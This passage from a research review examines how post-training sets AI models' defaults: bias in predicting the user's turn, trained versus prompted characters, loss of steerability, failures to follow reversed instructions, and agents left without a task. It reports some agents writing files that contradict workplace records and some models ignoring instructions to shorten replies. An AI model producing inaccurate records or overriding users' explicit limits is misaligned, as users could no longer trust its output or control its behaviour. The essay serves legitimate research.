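Base models showed almost no bias at any size, apart from a mild one in Qwen 2.5 72B. Larger post-trained models generally had a stronger bias, but Gemma 3 4B had a slight bias in the opposite direction, which Nguyen could not explain.

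Nguyen tested the post-trained models in plain text and in their templates, leaving the user's turn open for the model to continue. The template didn't consistently strengthen the bias, so the bias comes mainly from the weights. Nguyen tested the base models only in plain text, so, as in Maczan's study, the interaction between post-training and the template can't be calculated.

In checkpoints of Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct, the bias was absent in the base model and after supervised fine-tuning, then jumped during DPO. The 32B Think model went through the same kinds of training without developing it. Its preference data paired reasoning from a stronger and a weaker model, whereas the Instruct model's paired chat replies. Nguyen concludes that the bias comes from preference training on how an assistant should behave. That fits the evidence, but the two models' training also differed in other ways,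 so a direct test would swap only the preference data.

The model might instead have learned from its training conversations what users tend to want. Nguyen objects that safety data contains many harmful requests, which should make a model predict more harm from users. This objection is fairly weak because safety prompts are a small part of typical training data. They make up about 5% of Olmo 3's fine-tuning set, for example.

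A test with narrow fine-tuning is more convincing. Nguyen took models that other researchers had trained to give bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports. The users in that training data made ordinary requests, and only the assistant's turns counted toward the training loss. In Llama 3.1 8B, the bias changed from 0.08 to −0.17 after training on the financial advice and to −0.14 after training on the sports advice. In two Qwen models, it shrank but stayed positive. Training the assistant to behave badly therefore changed the model's predictions about the user, although the data contained no evidence that users had become worse.

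The bias also tracked the assistant's own preferences. Nguyen asked six models directly which task in each pair they would rather perform. The harmful tasks a model avoided most strongly tended to produce the largest bias on the user's turn, with a correlation of 0.62 across the models.

So at least one of the assistant's preferences affects text outside its own turn. Nguyen acknowledges that the results can't show whether the character influences how the network writes other speakers or post-training gave the network itself a preference. The results also concern harmlessness, not helpfulness. A similar test of helpfulness would have the model complete a partial user message and check whether post-training makes the user more helpful too. This is plausible, since models that simulate users tend to sound like assistants.

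### Training in a different character

Another test is to give a model the same new character through training and, separately, through a prompt. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch et al., 2025) did this with three post-trained open-weight models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. It used 11 personas, including sarcastic, poetic, loving, over-apologetic and malicious assistants.

For each persona, they wrote about ten first-person statements, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter". Another model, GLM 4.5 Air, read these statements and answered prompts in character. The model being trained answered the same prompts without adopting the persona. DPO then trained it to favour GLM's answers over its own. The training examples left out the statements, much as context distillation removes the prompt.

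Next, the newly trained model wrote 10,000 reflections on its own character and 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. The researchers fine-tuned it on these texts to teach it details of the character that the original statements didn't cover.

To test how firmly the models held their personas, the researchers gave them 500 new prompts with an added instruction to drop any role-play and answer in line with their real identity. They used eight versions of this instruction. A classifier then used each response to predict which of the 11 personas the model had. For comparison, the researchers gave other copies of the models their personas through a system prompt or activation steering.

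The classifier recognised the trained characters most reliably on average. Models with a system prompt often went back to sounding like an ordinary helpful assistant. Steering was much more robust than prompting in Llama and Gemma, but worked poorly in Qwen.

However, the instruction means different things depending on where the model's character comes from. A model that is sarcastic only because of its system prompt obeys the user by dropping the sarcasm, but a model with sarcasm in its weights may have no other "real identity" to return to. The test is therefore better for finding which character a model treats as its own than for measuring the strength of two competing instructions. Finding that character is also more useful for studying defaults, because the default is the character that remains when the prompt doesn't assign one.

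A second test put the old character into the conversation. The original model answered a prompt in its usual manner, the user wrote "Tell me more", and the retrained model had to continue. The table gives the classifier's F1 score, which combines how many responses from each persona it finds with how many of its labels are correct, and is 1 for a perfect classifier:

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
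|---|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| DPO and the model's own texts | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

After DPO alone, one ordinary answer in the context sometimes brought back the old assistant. The additional fine-tuning made this much less common. Even trained characters that appear reliably at the start of a conversation can evidently differ in how easily the context displaces them. But this table compares two kinds of training and includes no prompted or steered models, so it doesn't show how much training improves on a prompt.

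Maiya and colleagues also had a judge model choose the more coherent of two responses in the same character. The trained models beat the prompted ones 89% of the time in Llama and 93% in Qwen, but only 57% in Gemma, barely distinguishable from chance. The trained models beat the steered ones between 78% and 94% of the time. These figures probably overstate the trained models' advantage, because the judge, GLM 4.5 Air, had also written the in-character answers used to train them.

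The experiment began with models that were already assistants, so it shows how training can replace a default but not how the original default arose. Most of the personas also still tried to answer the user. When someone asked where to buy steroids, the sarcastic, poetic and caring versions of Llama all declined, each in its own style. An assistant that repairs line 12 sarcastically is no less helpful, but the classifier would detect only the sarcasm.

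### What the designs can prove about helpfulness

Each design could establish something definite about helpfulness if researchers counted helpful replies instead of disclaimers, predictions or jokes:

| Design | What it could prove | What it couldn't prove |
|---|---|---|
| Both models in both formats | How much the weights, the template and their combination add | Which training stage or data changed the weights |
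| The same three conditions as Maczan | That the weights add something without a template | Whether the template would help a base model too |
| Gradual change of weights, fixed prompt | That the behaviour follows the weights | Whether the template matters |
| Prediction of the user's turn | That post-training affects more than the assistant's lines | Whether the assistant itself is helpful |
| Trained against prompted character | Which of the two persists when the prompt changes | What made the original model helpful |

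The traits that these studies measured are imperfect substitutes for helpfulness. A model can predict human choices badly and still give excellent advice. Few users need a model to choose at random, and disclaimers may make an answer less useful. Harmlessness can conflict with helpfulness, as when a model refuses a reasonable request. The studies do show that post-training changes the weights in ways that persist when the format changes, so helpfulness probably doesn't depend wholly on the template either. That is an inference from other traits, though, and the template's share of helpfulness could be quite different. Even for self-description, the template's share varied greatly with the prompt.

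The comparisons by Hewitt and colleagues are more relevant because a judge chose the better answer to an instruction. But a win rate combines the model's willingness to answer with the quality of its answer. A better test of the default would have the judge first decide whether the reply addresses the user's problem, then score its quality separately.

It would also need different messages for different kinds of help. Plain questions are enough to test answering. Testing task completion requires a harness whose instructions don't already tell the model to finish, and a way to keep the base model's output readable without showing it an assistant at work. To test initiative, researchers would have to send messages that contain no request and no added sentence about being helpful, then count the work the model starts anyway.

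## How far a prompt can override the default

Giving a model an instruction that conflicts with a default can show how firmly training has fixed that default. For example, an assistant might normally fix a line of code and then add a test. If it leaves out the test when the user writes "only fix the line", the user can override the habit. Adding the test anyway would suggest that training had a stronger effect. In *Open Character Training*, trained characters often persisted despite requests for something else.

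A model may also fail to comply because it misunderstands the instruction or can't carry it out. Researchers have to rule out both explanations before attributing the failure to the default.

### Default collapse and steerability loss

Dierking and colleagues distinguish two possible effects of post-training. In default collapse, a model's responses to neutral prompts express one perspective and rarely any other. In steerability loss, explicit requests for another perspective become less effective, so users need stronger or less natural wording, or can't get that perspective at all.

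Having a collapsed default and being steerable are separate properties. An assistant that always adds a test but drops it on request has a collapsed default and is fully steerable. A base model has no settled way to continue the message about line 12, but "only fix the line" may not steer it either, because it may treat those words as one more sentence of the forum post.

Some invented numbers show how the strength of a default and a model's steerability could still be linked. Suppose an instruction divides the odds of the default behaviour by 100. A model that adds a test in 90% of its replies would now do so in 8%, but a model that adds one in 99.9% would do so in 91%. Without the instruction, users would hardly notice the difference. Training can therefore keep reducing steerability after the default looks settled. It can also weaken the instruction's effect, so that the same words divide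 the odds by 10 instead of 100.

### Training a model towards one side

In experiments by Dierking and colleagues, one-sided training quickly shifted the models' default opinions and also made the models harder to steer. The questions cover six dimensions of cultural values, each with two opposing poles. One question, for example, is whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it flexible. The researchers trained twelve copies of each model, one for each pole. They used supervised fine-tuning on Llama 3.1, Gemma 4 and the closed GPT-4.1 mini, as well as RLHF on Llama and DPO on GPT-4.1 mini.

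They then tested the copies on 1,536 questions left out of training. For the steering test, the system prompt described one pole and told the model to follow it "without exception", even against its usual preference. A question counted as steerable only if the model chose the matching answer under both poles' prompts, so a model that ignored the instruction would score zero. The researchers also removed the answer options and had a judge model rate free-text replies from 1 to 7, where 4 is balanced and 7 fully expresses the pole in question.

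The results for Llama 3.1 under supervised fine-tuning were:

| Training updates | Default lean towards the trained pole, free text | Steerable questions, multiple choice (%) | Follows a request for the opposite pole, free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 88 | 6.28 |
| 48 | 5.54 | 27 | 5.94 |
| 1,314 | 6.11 | 0.7 | 4.89 |
| Final model | 6.09 | 0.9 | 5.12 |

The runs lasted between 1,314 and 1,524 updates, so most of the multiple-choice steerability disappeared in the first 4% of training. Gemma 4 and GPT-4.1 mini also became harder to steer.

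After 1,314 updates, Llama almost never picked the opposite pole's answer to multiple-choice questions when prompted to, but its free-text replies still leaned towards that pole on request. The near-zero multiple-choice scores therefore exaggerate how much control a user would lose in an ordinary conversation. The loss may have been worst in multiple choice because training used only that format.

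The DPO runs are good evidence that a collapsed default can remain steerable. GPT-4.1 mini's default collapsed almost completely at every training strength, but steerability stayed above 80% at the weakest setting and fell below 25% at the strongest. This is what one would expect if training kept widening the odds in favor of the default after it had settled.

Some RLHF runs showed the opposite combination. With a fairly strong pull towards the starting model (β = 10), Llama chose the trained side by default on only 57% of questions, but its average score for following prompts towards either side in free text fell from 6.28 to 4.31. Under the weakest pull (β = 1000), the score fell only to 5.38. However, the judge rejected about a third of the replies from both sets of models as malformed, so training had also damaged their ability to write well-formed replies.

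Even a slight majority in the preference data could move the default, as the reweighting formula predicts. When 55% of the labels favoured one pole, models from the strongest RLHF runs chose that pole 70% of the time.

### "Can't" or "won't"

Dierking and colleagues distinguish two reasons why steering might fail: the model can't identify which answer fits the requested perspective (a "can't" failure), or it can but still gives the other answer (a "won't" failure). To tell these apart, they described a perspective and asked the model which of the two answers matched it, specifying that they were not asking for the model's own preference.

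Llama's score on this recognition test fell from 76% to 11% during fine-tuning, and recognition also failed on most of the questions where steering failed. Open refusal to follow the instruction seemed to account for only a small share of the steering failures.

The researchers then trained the collapsed Llama models on recognition questions alone, with correct answers for both poles. Recognition rose to 94% and steerability to 95%, while the models still chose the originally trained side by default on 90% of questions. The added training restored the models' ability to follow the instruction and mostly preserved their default. One of the twelve copies, however, chose the trained side by default on only 35% of questions.

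The recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, so the models may only have learned to pick the answer that matches a stated principle. Recognition is also not necessary for steering. Before any training, Llama could be steered on 88% of questions but passed the recognition test on only 76%.

A second experiment casts more doubt on the explanation. It used political survey questions on which very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans mostly disagree. After training towards one group, Llama's steerability fell from 46% to 31% even though its recognition rose from 13% to 33%, so lost recognition can't explain the drop. Recognition training still raised steerability to 66%, with the default at 90%, so the evidence that this training works is stronger than the evidence for the explanation behind it.

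All these results concern values, not helpfulness. Each copy learned from about 220 to 250 questions that always favoured one side, and the researchers ran each configuration only once. Ordinary post-training rewards following requests such as "only fix the line" as part of being helpful, but the one-sided training never rewarded switching sides. The default to help may therefore be easier to override than a trained opinion.

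Released instruct models are also somewhat less steerable than their base versions. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman et al., 2025) compared the base and instruct versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B on tasks that required adapting to examples in the prompt, such as predicting a person's next survey answer from their earlier answers. The instruct version was significantly less accurate in 35 of 76 comparisons and more accurate in 7. On general tests of ability, which also came with examples, it did better in 8 of 24 comparisons and worse in 2.

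Instruct models can evidently still use examples, but they have more trouble when the examples should change their predictions. The effect on accuracy can be small, as on one set of survey answers where Gemma's accuracy fell from 42.1% to 40.4%. Steering with examples also differs from steering with an instruction, so this evidence supports the controlled experiment only indirectly.

### Asking for less help

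*Boundary Suppression Asymmetry in Post-trained Assistants* (Han, 2026) studies answers that include too much, a behavior closer to helpfulness. Han fine-tuned three variants of Qwen2.5-1.5B on the same tasks with different example replies. The baseline's example replies were proportionate to the question. Another variant was trained to avoid under-answering by adding context, completing the answer or offering related help. The minimal variant was trained to give only what was sufficient.

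Han then gave the variants 50 new items in Chinese, with instructions to limit the reply. The table shows the average length in Chinese characters:

| Instruction | Baseline | Trained against under-answering | Gap (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give enough information without rambling | 23.44 | 33.78 | 10.34 (1.78 to 19.84) |
| Keep to the minimum sufficient scope | 22.16 | 40.38 | 18.22 (7.96 to 31.68) |
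| Don't add help nobody asked for | 24.10 | 28.64 | 4.54 (−0.48 to 9.78) |

When told to keep to the minimum, the variant trained against under-answering wrote 82% more than the baseline, though this was only about 18 more characters. The gap was smallest when the instruction named unrequested help directly, and the interval for that gap includes zero. Users may get more control by forbidding the specific addition they don't want than by asking for a narrow answer, but 50 items are too few to establish this.

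Extra text can come from planning too much or from failing to stop. Han tested stopping by giving each variant the beginning of a reply, already sufficient on its own, and letting it continue. The variant trained against under-answering stopped immediately in 48 of 100 cases, compared with 62 for the baseline and 63 for the minimal variant. It added 4.08 characters on average, compared with 2.54 for the baseline, but the interval for the difference just includes zero (−0.01 to 3.66).

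The gap was larger in the replications. In the main experiment, each variant's training examples used a different system prompt, so Han trained new variants with a shared one. The 1.5B model trained against under-answering averaged 93 characters across the tests that asked for limited replies, compared with 50 for its baseline. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the figures were 82 and 33. In the stopping test, this larger model stopped immediately in 3 of 100 cases after training against under-answering, compared with 49 for its baseline. SmolLM2 1.7B, which Han tested in English, showed the same ordering.

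These lengths could reflect the training examples as well as resistance to instructions. The variant trained against under-answering learned from longer examples, so it might write more under any prompt and still shorten its replies when asked. Han acknowledges that the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. A fairer comparison is with the same model's replies under a neutral prompt. In a probe of 24 replies, this variant averaged 56 characters under a neutral prompt and 75 when told to give a minimal answer. The instruction didn't shorten its replies, but the sample is tiny.

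The study has one author, its models are small, and its 240 sets of training examples all derive from 12 source cases. Its main strength is that it holds the starting model, set of tasks and training method constant across variants.

Han also told several released models not to suggest a next step, a common way for assistants to offer more help, and compliance varied by model. A Qwen model complied fully on 13 of 16 prompts, as many as a closed Claude model. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied fully on 7 and partly on 9. A small DeepSeek chat model ignored the instruction on 7.

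### Giving the wrong answer on request

Another way to test a default is to reverse a familiar task. Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, gave post-trained Qwen3.5 models the same input with a standard and a non-standard instruction. The non-standard instruction asked for an incorrect option in a multiple-choice test, the opposite sentiment of a text, or twice the answer to a mathematics problem. They counted how often a model still gave the ordinary answer, using only the questions it had answered correctly under the standard instruction:

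failure rate = P(ordinary answer under the non-standard instruction | correct under the standard one)

This condition matters because a model that can't solve a problem may avoid the ordinary answer by accident. The table gives the failure rate in per cent for one dataset of each kind:

| Model size | Choose an incorrect option (reading test) | Reverse the sentiment (film reviews) | Double the answer (arithmetic) |
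|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 95.7 | 93.6 | 60.7 |
| 2B | 98.0 | 84.1 | 21.5 |
| 4B | 80.7 | 36.8 | 19.9 |
| 9B | 25.1 | 49.9 | 5.2 |
| 27B | 4.2 | 8.6 | 17.7 |

The smallest model answered 70% of the reading questions correctly, then gave nearly all the same correct answers when told to get them wrong. A model choosing among the four options at random would have picked the correct one only about 25% of the time, so confusion alone doesn't explain this result. Larger models were mostly much better at following such instructions, although the 27B model returned the undoubled answer more often than the 9B model in the arithmetic test. The 0.8B model's 60.7% in that test means little, because it had solved only about 16 of the 180 problems.

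The wording of the instruction made a large difference for medium-sized models. Farajidizaji and Raina averaged results over three versions of each instruction. When the 9B model had to reverse the sentiment of financial news, its average failure rate was 57%, with a standard deviation of 47 points. With only three versions, those figures are possible only if one version nearly always worked and the other two mostly failed. So if one wording fails to override a default, another may still succeed.

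The small models may also have lacked the ability to comply. In the multiple-choice and sentiment tasks, the researchers switched off written-out reasoning and read the answer from the model's first token. The model therefore had to identify the right answer and replace it with another in one step. That is harder than leaving out an unrequested test, so these failure rates don't measure only the strength of the default.

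*Inverse IFEval* covers a wider range of habits. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse IFEval*, looked for conventions in fine-tuning data and wrote instructions that reverse them. Their 1,012 questions in Chinese and English include requests for deliberate typing errors, code without comments, and ten pieces of advice with no list or paragraph breaks. Another type has no correct option and tests whether the model points this out. The table gives some English scores for open-weight models:

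| Model | Overall | Code without comments | Unusual formatting | Deliberately wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 64.6 | 85.0 | 71.7 | 32.6 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 54.2 | 79.7 | 57.9 | 58.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 46.4 | 85.0 | 39.4 | 25.1 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | 40.3 | 85.4 | 21.7 | 21.9 |

The best closed model, o3-high, scored 75.7 overall. Within one model, some habits were much easier to override than others. Qwen3-235B Instruct usually left out comments on request but rarely changed its usual formatting. Song and colleagues found similar unevenness when they used prompts to try to change agents' habits.

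Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures to habits from supervised fine-tuning. That is plausible, but they tested no base models. They acknowledge that their questions are artificial and compare the benchmark to an IQ test, which measures an ability with problems that people don't meet in daily life. The models they tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are more useful for comparing habits than for judging current releases.

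### Would better instruction training be enough?

A developer could reply that none of this is a reason to weaken the default. On this view, models need better training in following instructions, so that they can help fully by default and still do less when asked.

Recognition training is the best evidence for this reply because it restored steerability in Llama while keeping most of the default. Larger models were also better at reversing familiar tasks, and Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen3 models followed unusual instructions better when they reasoned before answering. None of these improvements in ability required a weaker default.

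However, general instruction training doesn't reliably produce this control. Qwen3-235B Instruct ranked 5th of 15 models on the ordinary IFEval benchmark but last on *Inverse IFEval*. Size alone may not prevent unrequested additions either. Han's 7B model stopped less often than the 1.5B one, though the 7B model had already been through instruction training, so size wasn't the only difference. Developers probably need to train specifically on requests that go against the model's habits. Recognition training had the advantage that the alternative the test would request was known in advance.

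Some apparent fixes also work by changing the default. Han used preference training to shorten the replies of the model trained against under-answering, but the prompt still had little effect on their length. The model averaged 13 characters when told to keep to the minimum, 12 under a neutral prompt, and 14 when asked for enough information.

Sorensen and colleagues tried to preserve steerability from the start. They fine-tuned base models on tasks from more than 40 data sources, computing the loss only on the outputs. Each training text contained many examples from the same person or process, so the model could predict later outputs better by adapting to earlier ones. In 15 comparisons of multiple-choice accuracy on new tasks, the resulting models matched the base models in 10, beat them in 3 and did worse in 2. So post-training doesn't have to reduce this kind of steerability. But these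 models weren't chat assistants, and combining this training with a strong default to help might be harder.

So the reply is probably right that developers can keep a strong default and make it easy to override, provided they train and test for both. But an easy override doesn't help users who don't know that an answer favours one view, or that a shorter one was possible. They have no reason to ask for anything else, so they still get the default.

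Dierking and colleagues propose a way to control the default directly. The developer chooses a target mix of perspectives, q(s), and training balances it against the mix that ordinary RLHF would produce:

p(s) ∝ p_RLHF(s)^(1−α) × q(s)^α

Here s is a perspective, and α sets the target's influence, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). If a model trained with RLHF would express one of two views 95% of the time and the target is an even split, setting α to 0.5 lowers that share to 81%. The formula changes how often each view appears but keeps RLHF's relative probabilities for the responses within each view. In two preliminary experiments, a practical version of the method moved the default mix on one value closer to its target while reward training pushed another value towards one side. The researchers have yet to establish whether models trained this way remain steerable.

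## What agents do when no task is given

Tests of steerability change what the model is asked to do. Removing the request tests a different part of the default. Suppose an agent has access to the folder with the crashing script, and nobody has sent it a message. An agent that looks for work by default will run the script, find the crash on line 12 and repair it, while one that responds to requests by default may read a few files and then wait. Both would repair the line if a user wrote "fix it", so a test that includes a request can't show which default an agent has.

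*Beyond Reactivity* (2025) distinguishes reactive agents, which respond to explicit instructions, from proactive agents, which anticipate a need and act without being told. Most agent benchmarks can't measure this difference. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) notes that common ones, including SWE-bench, assume the developer has already formulated the task.

An agent's prompt can never be empty, because it has to include descriptions of the tools. Researchers usually also tell the agent that it may choose what to do. This is an instruction too, and its wording affects the results.

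### Four workplaces with nothing assigned

Kozachek and Srivastava (2026), in *Read and Ignore*, gave ten models access to four simulated workplaces: a city dividing up a participatory budget, a hospital planning its ward cover, a college assembling a course catalogue and a municipality monitoring its waterways. Each workplace is a folder of records, procedures, schedules and notes on the people involved. The folders also contain unfinished business, such as reviews awaiting a decision, gaps in the data and inequities that can be found only by comparing files. The team in each scenario has the authority to resolve these problems, and the records show how.

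Only the agent changes the contents of a folder, and no colleague sends a message during the run, so no outside event can prompt the agent to start work. The agent can list, read, write and append to files, create folders, run Python and end the run. It writes a thought with each action.

The system prompt set the agent's degree of freedom with one of four sentences:

- "Do what you want."
- "Explore the environment and decide what to do."
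- "You have no assigned task."
- "Create a short text file summarizing the files in the directory."

The first three prompts are open-ended, and the fourth sets an explicit task for comparison. Each model ran 15 times with each prompt in each workplace, for 2,400 runs of up to 50 turns.

| | Open-ended prompts | Explicit task |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 1,800 | 600 |
| Read the workplace's records (%) | 96.9 | 50.0 |
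| Produced a file or a self-chosen task (%) | 18.7 | 86.0 |

Without a task, the agents nearly always looked at the records but seldom did anything with them. In 32.4% of the open-ended runs, the agent wrote in its thoughts that it needed an instruction or clarification. In 51.7%, it wrote no file, didn't mention needing an instruction and didn't say that the files should stay as they were. When explicitly asked to summarise the records, most agents wrote a summary, but in half the runs the agent never opened the records.

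The 18.7% includes a lot of worthless output. Kozachek and Srivastava also sorted the open-ended runs by the files they left. Of these runs, 83.0% left no file, 6.3% left only boilerplate, such as a "hello world" file, and 1.4% left claims that contradicted the records. Only 9.3% left a file with content that the researchers could check and found correct.

The models differed greatly. The table gives the share of open-ended runs that produced a file or a self-chosen task, both in the workplaces and in an almost empty sandbox from Kozachek's earlier work:

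| Model | Weights | Empty sandbox (%) | Workplaces (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | Open | 98.7 | 90.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Open | 49.3 | 33.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Closed | 10.7 | 32.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Open | 0.0 | 18.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Closed | 0.0 | 4.4 |
| Mistral Small 2603 | Open | 1.3 | 3.3 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Open | 0.0 | 2.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | Open | 0.0 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Closed | 0.0 | 0.6 |
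| Gemma 3 12B | Open | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| All ten | | 16.0 | 18.7 |

Apertus accounts for almost half of the overall rate in the workplaces, and the other nine models average 10.7%. It was active but often produced little of use, and 52% of its open-ended runs left only boilerplate. Llama was similar. In one typical run, the model spent 36 of its 50 turns listing directories, created four empty directories and wrote the same placeholder file three times.

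The table understates what Claude Sonnet 4 did because it counts each turn by its main activity and can miss a file that the agent wrote during a turn with another label. About half of Claude's runs ended with a substantive file, although 13.3% of its runs left a file that contradicted the records.

The sandbox comparison covers 1,000 runs of the same ten models, 750 of them open-ended. If agents had been idle in the sandbox only because it contained nothing to work on, they should have done much more in the workplaces. The overall rate barely changed, and the difference could be chance. What did change was how often agents said they needed an instruction, which rose from 1.2% of open-ended runs to 32.4%. (Gemma's zero in the sandbox means little, because the harness couldn't parse over half of its turns there. In the workplaces, it used the tools correctly and still produced nothing.)

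### Noticing a problem without acting on it

In 600 further runs, the prompt was "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing," which a busy manager might well say. It directs the agent to the files but leaves it to work out the task.

This prompt made little difference for nine of the models, which produced something in 19% of runs, compared with 17% under the open-ended prompts. They named at least one of the unresolved problems in 59% of runs but worked on one in only 3.1%, or about one in twenty of the runs where they named one. GLM-4.5-Air named a problem in every run and never worked on one. Failure to notice the problems therefore can't fully explain why these models didn't act.

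The tenth model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which replaced Sonnet 4 because the provider no longer served it. It worked on a problem in 87% of runs, but in 35% it left a file that contradicted the records. It also wrote in 97% of runs that it needed an instruction, so an agent may work without an instruction even when it writes that it needs one.

The agents had no way to message a user, an important gap in the study that Kozachek and Srivastava acknowledge. An agent that would have asked "Shall I deal with the overdue reviews?" therefore counts as inactive. Judging by the 32.4%, many might have asked, but nobody knows how many would have done the work after a reply.

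The rates for individual models are also unstable. In the education workplace, Qwen2.5 7B said it needed an instruction in 60% of runs with "Do what you want." It did so in 0% of runs with one rewording of that sentence and 100% with another, from ten runs each. When one set of 15 Llama runs was repeated, the production rate rose from 53% to 100%. The difference between open-ended and explicit prompts is much larger than the overall change between environments, but a gap of 10 or 20 points between two models may not reflect a real difference.

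Most of the open-weight models were also small or fairly old by late 2026. The study included no base models, so it can't show whether post-training made these models wait for a task.

### Harnesses that keep an agent busy

An earlier experiment produced almost the opposite result. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI three times each, with no task. No agent spent its run waiting. In seven of the 18 runs, the agent built projects. In the other eleven, it examined itself, either by testing predictions about its own behaviour or by writing philosophy about its nature.

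One agent using OpenAI's o3 began by reviewing what it already knew about ant colonies. It devised a new search algorithm inspired by them, wrote a Python simulation that it could not run, and found four bugs by reasoning through the code. All six runs of o3 and GPT-5 produced projects of this kind, while all three runs of Claude Opus 4.1 turned to philosophy.

The setup probably explains much of this activity. The system prompt described an agent "designed for continuous exploration" and instructed it that "you must proactively choose what to explore", so waiting would have meant disobeying the prompt. The harness also ran the model for ten cycles, using each final output as the next input. An agent that wrote "ready for instructions" would have received only its own message back.

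The agents could message a human operator, whose replies sometimes encouraged them further. For example, the operator told one Gemini agent that the purpose was to see what it would do with its freedom. Apart from these messages and a memory store, the agents had nothing to examine, so their own nature was an obvious subject.

Claude Sonnet 4 took part in both studies. It examined itself in all three of Szeider's runs, but in the workplaces it typically read each file once, wrote a summary and stopped. The difference must come from the prompt, the harness, the available material or the sampling settings, but too many of these changed at once to tell which mattered most. The models also differed consistently from one another inside Szeider's harness, so the choice of model matters too. Szeider suggests repeating the test with open-source models.

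*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of the prompt. The study ran six agents for about twelve weeks on a platform that wakes them on a schedule. One used an open-weight model, Gemma 4 26B, and the others used closed models. At first, nearly all of the agents' chat messages were reactions to people or other agents. The platform's default prompt described the agent as a "personal assistant" with no independent goals and discouraged it from speaking unless somebody addressed it.

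The researchers removed those instructions, described the agent as artificial life instead, and replaced "Assistant" and "User" with "Self" and "Other" in the transcripts the agent read. Self-started messages rose steeply, so the prompt probably caused at least some of the earlier reactivity. Masumori and colleagues caution that they changed other parts of the system during the same period. They also pooled the results of all six agents and counted a message as self-started if nobody had written in the previous 15 minutes, which is a loose test of initiative. Even after the change, the agents were much worse at finding problems worth solving than at solving problems they were given.

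### Free time and self-chosen tasks

An agent's capability also affects what it does without a task. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models, including several open-weight ones such as gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, up to ten turns of "free time" with a command line and web access. Models with higher scores on a general capability index made more tool calls (a correlation of 0.65) and explored more topics. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro drew mathematical patterns, and GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek V3 often got confused by the tools and quit early. Some of the inactivity in the workplaces may therefore reflect limited ability, and newer open-weight models might do more.

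But a more active model isn't necessarily more helpful. In another part of the study, the models could write about anything, and a labelling model classed 336 of the 400 essays as "contemplative". Memory and attention were the most common themes, and few essays tried to inform or instruct. The words "free time" in the prompt encourage this sort of writing, so the models may partly have been following the prompt. When the models had to choose which of two questions to answer, they tended to pick the one where a good answer could help more, but they had a stronger preference for questions that invited the kind of reflection found in their essays.

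A harness can also require the model to set itself a task. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) made Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, write its own task before acting when the user supplied none. The model solved these tasks very well, but they were stock programming exercises: a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a prime-number checker and several programs for recognising square numbers. It often repeated a task because it had failed to record completing it.

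The model didn't look through its files for something to do unless the prompt encouraged exploration, and then it often got stuck rereading the same files. Nachkov and colleagues suggest that it had probably never been trained to generate tasks. Their evidence is qualitative and comes from a single small model, but the explanation fits how developers train agents. A training environment normally gives the agent a task and rewards it for completing that task, not for learning which tasks are worth starting.

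Developers could train for initiative if they wanted it. *ProactiveBench* (2026) used reinforcement learning to reward image models for making suggestions when they were unsure what a picture showed. As the reward grew, the suggestion rate of Qwen2.5-VL-3B rose from 0.4 to 15.1. Making a suggestion about an unclear picture takes much less initiative than finding an overdue review and dealing with it, but the result shows that post-training can increase at least one form of initiative.

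### Almost nothing in the prompt

Researchers can also remove the harness and give the model little more than an opening phrase. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* did this with 16 post-trained open-weight models, using 36 openings such as "Actually," and "Let's break this down." The models received these as plain text, without a chat template, and produced 256,000 samples.

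When given no task, the models mostly wrote about a subject of their own. Programming and mathematics made up just over half of the text from OpenAI's gpt-oss models. Llama models wrote literature most often, and Qwen models frequently wrote multiple-choice exam questions. In one sample, a gpt-oss model worked through what looked like a programming contest problem that no one had given it.

The study labelled each text by topic, not by whether it addressed a user, so the labels don't show how often the assistant persona appeared. But there are traces of it in the roughly 7% of samples that ended in endless repetition, where the repeated text often included phrases such as "feel free to" and "let me know". Those and two similar expressions appeared in 27.8% of Qwen's repetitive samples and 26.9% of gpt-oss's, but only 0.6% of DeepSeek's.

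With the chat template, the models often responded to the same openings with a short question about what the user wanted. The reply to "Let's think step by step", for example, might be "What would you like to think through step by step?" The researchers attribute this to post-training, but they don't report how often it happened and didn't test any base models. Separating the effects of the weights and the template would require the two-by-two design.

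A related method, which *Magpie* (2024) uses to create training data, gives a chat model only the marker that opens the user's turn, with no text after it. *Every Sample Matters* (2025) explains that the model then writes a plausible user request and answers it once the template opens the assistant's turn. This suggests that post-trained models have learned a pattern in which help follows a request, which would also explain why many of them wait when there is no request.

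### Responding and starting work

Most of the open-weight models tested did almost nothing unless they were given a request. DeepSeek V3 finished the summary task in three turns in one run, but it produced something in only 1.7% of runs without a task. A model can therefore answer questions and complete tasks by default and still show almost no initiative. When agents did act without a task, it was often because the prompt demanded initiative, a loop prevented the agent from stopping, or the model filled folders with boilerplate.

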